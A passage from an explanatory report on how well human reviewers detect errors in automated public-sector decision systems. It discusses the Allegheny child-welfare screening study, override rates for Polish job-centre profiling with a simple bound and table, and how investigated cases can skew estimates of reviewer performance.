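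A weakness that is harder to assess is that the study's recalculated scores used later versions of the records, in which a different adult might appear as the suspected abuser. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the original scores of investigated families would be more likely to look too low, and workers would seem better at spotting errors than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected these ordinary changes to matter less than the false zeros, but they did not report results for the zeros alone.

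### What a low override rate can show

Few agencies can recalculate their scores in this way, but more know how many outputs their staff changed. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Counsellors could change the profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

Critics have taken this as a sign that counsellors merely confirmed what the computer suggested. They may be right, but the override rate alone cannot prove it. Suppose counsellors change a share o of all profiles and a share e of the profiles is wrong. They cannot have corrected more wrong profiles than the total number they changed, so

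detection rate ≤ o / e

With an override rate of 1%, the limit depends entirely on how often the software is wrong.

| Wrong profiles | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% |

The lowest possible detection rate is 0% in every row, because the counsellors might have changed only correct profiles. With an override rate of 1%, they caught at most 5% of the errors if one profile in five is wrong, but could have caught anywhere from none to all of them if one in 100 is.

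Even defining the error rate is difficult for the Polish profiles, because a profile involves a judgement about what help would suit someone, and counsellors may disagree without either being wrong. Researchers could ask experienced counsellors to assess a random sample of people without seeing the software's answer. If the counsellors chose a different profile from the software's for 20% of the sample, an override rate below 1% would be hard to defend.

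A high override rate is also inconclusive. Allegheny's workers declined a third of the mandatory labels, so they did not obey the tool blindly. But the evidence that they could recognise errors comes from comparing how they responded to wrong and correct scores, and an override count does not separate the two.

### Which cases become public

The cases in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands are well documented because so much went wrong. Journalists and parliaments have little reason to investigate an agency whose staff quietly correct most errors, so the documented cases can understate how often reviewers catch them. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers catch 80% of errors at 90 agencies and 20% at another ten, and that inquiries examine five of the weaker agencies but only one of the stronger ones. The average detection rate would be 74% across all 100 agencies but 30% across the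 six investigated.

Allegheny may be unrepresentative in the other direction, because a county that openly reports a fault and gives researchers its data may also train and support its staff better than most.

Inquiries are nevertheless good at explaining how a particular failure happened. They can obtain documents and question witnesses, and so reveal that an examiner had no discretion or that a Cabinet proposal left out the averaging. They are much worse at estimating how often reviewers elsewhere miss errors, because they rarely examine undisputed decisions.

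Even a complete review of disputed decisions leaves out the cases that should have been pursued but weren't. Michigan re-examined only people it had accused of fraud, so its review could not find fraud the software had missed. In Allegheny, nobody visited the families whose reports workers had declined to investigate, so the follow-up visits cannot show how many children the workers overlooked.

No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often reviewers detect errors in a live decision system. Such an audit would need either planted errors or a fault whose effects researchers could recalculate, as in Allegheny. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that technical faults like the county's are common and that organisations seldom disclose them.
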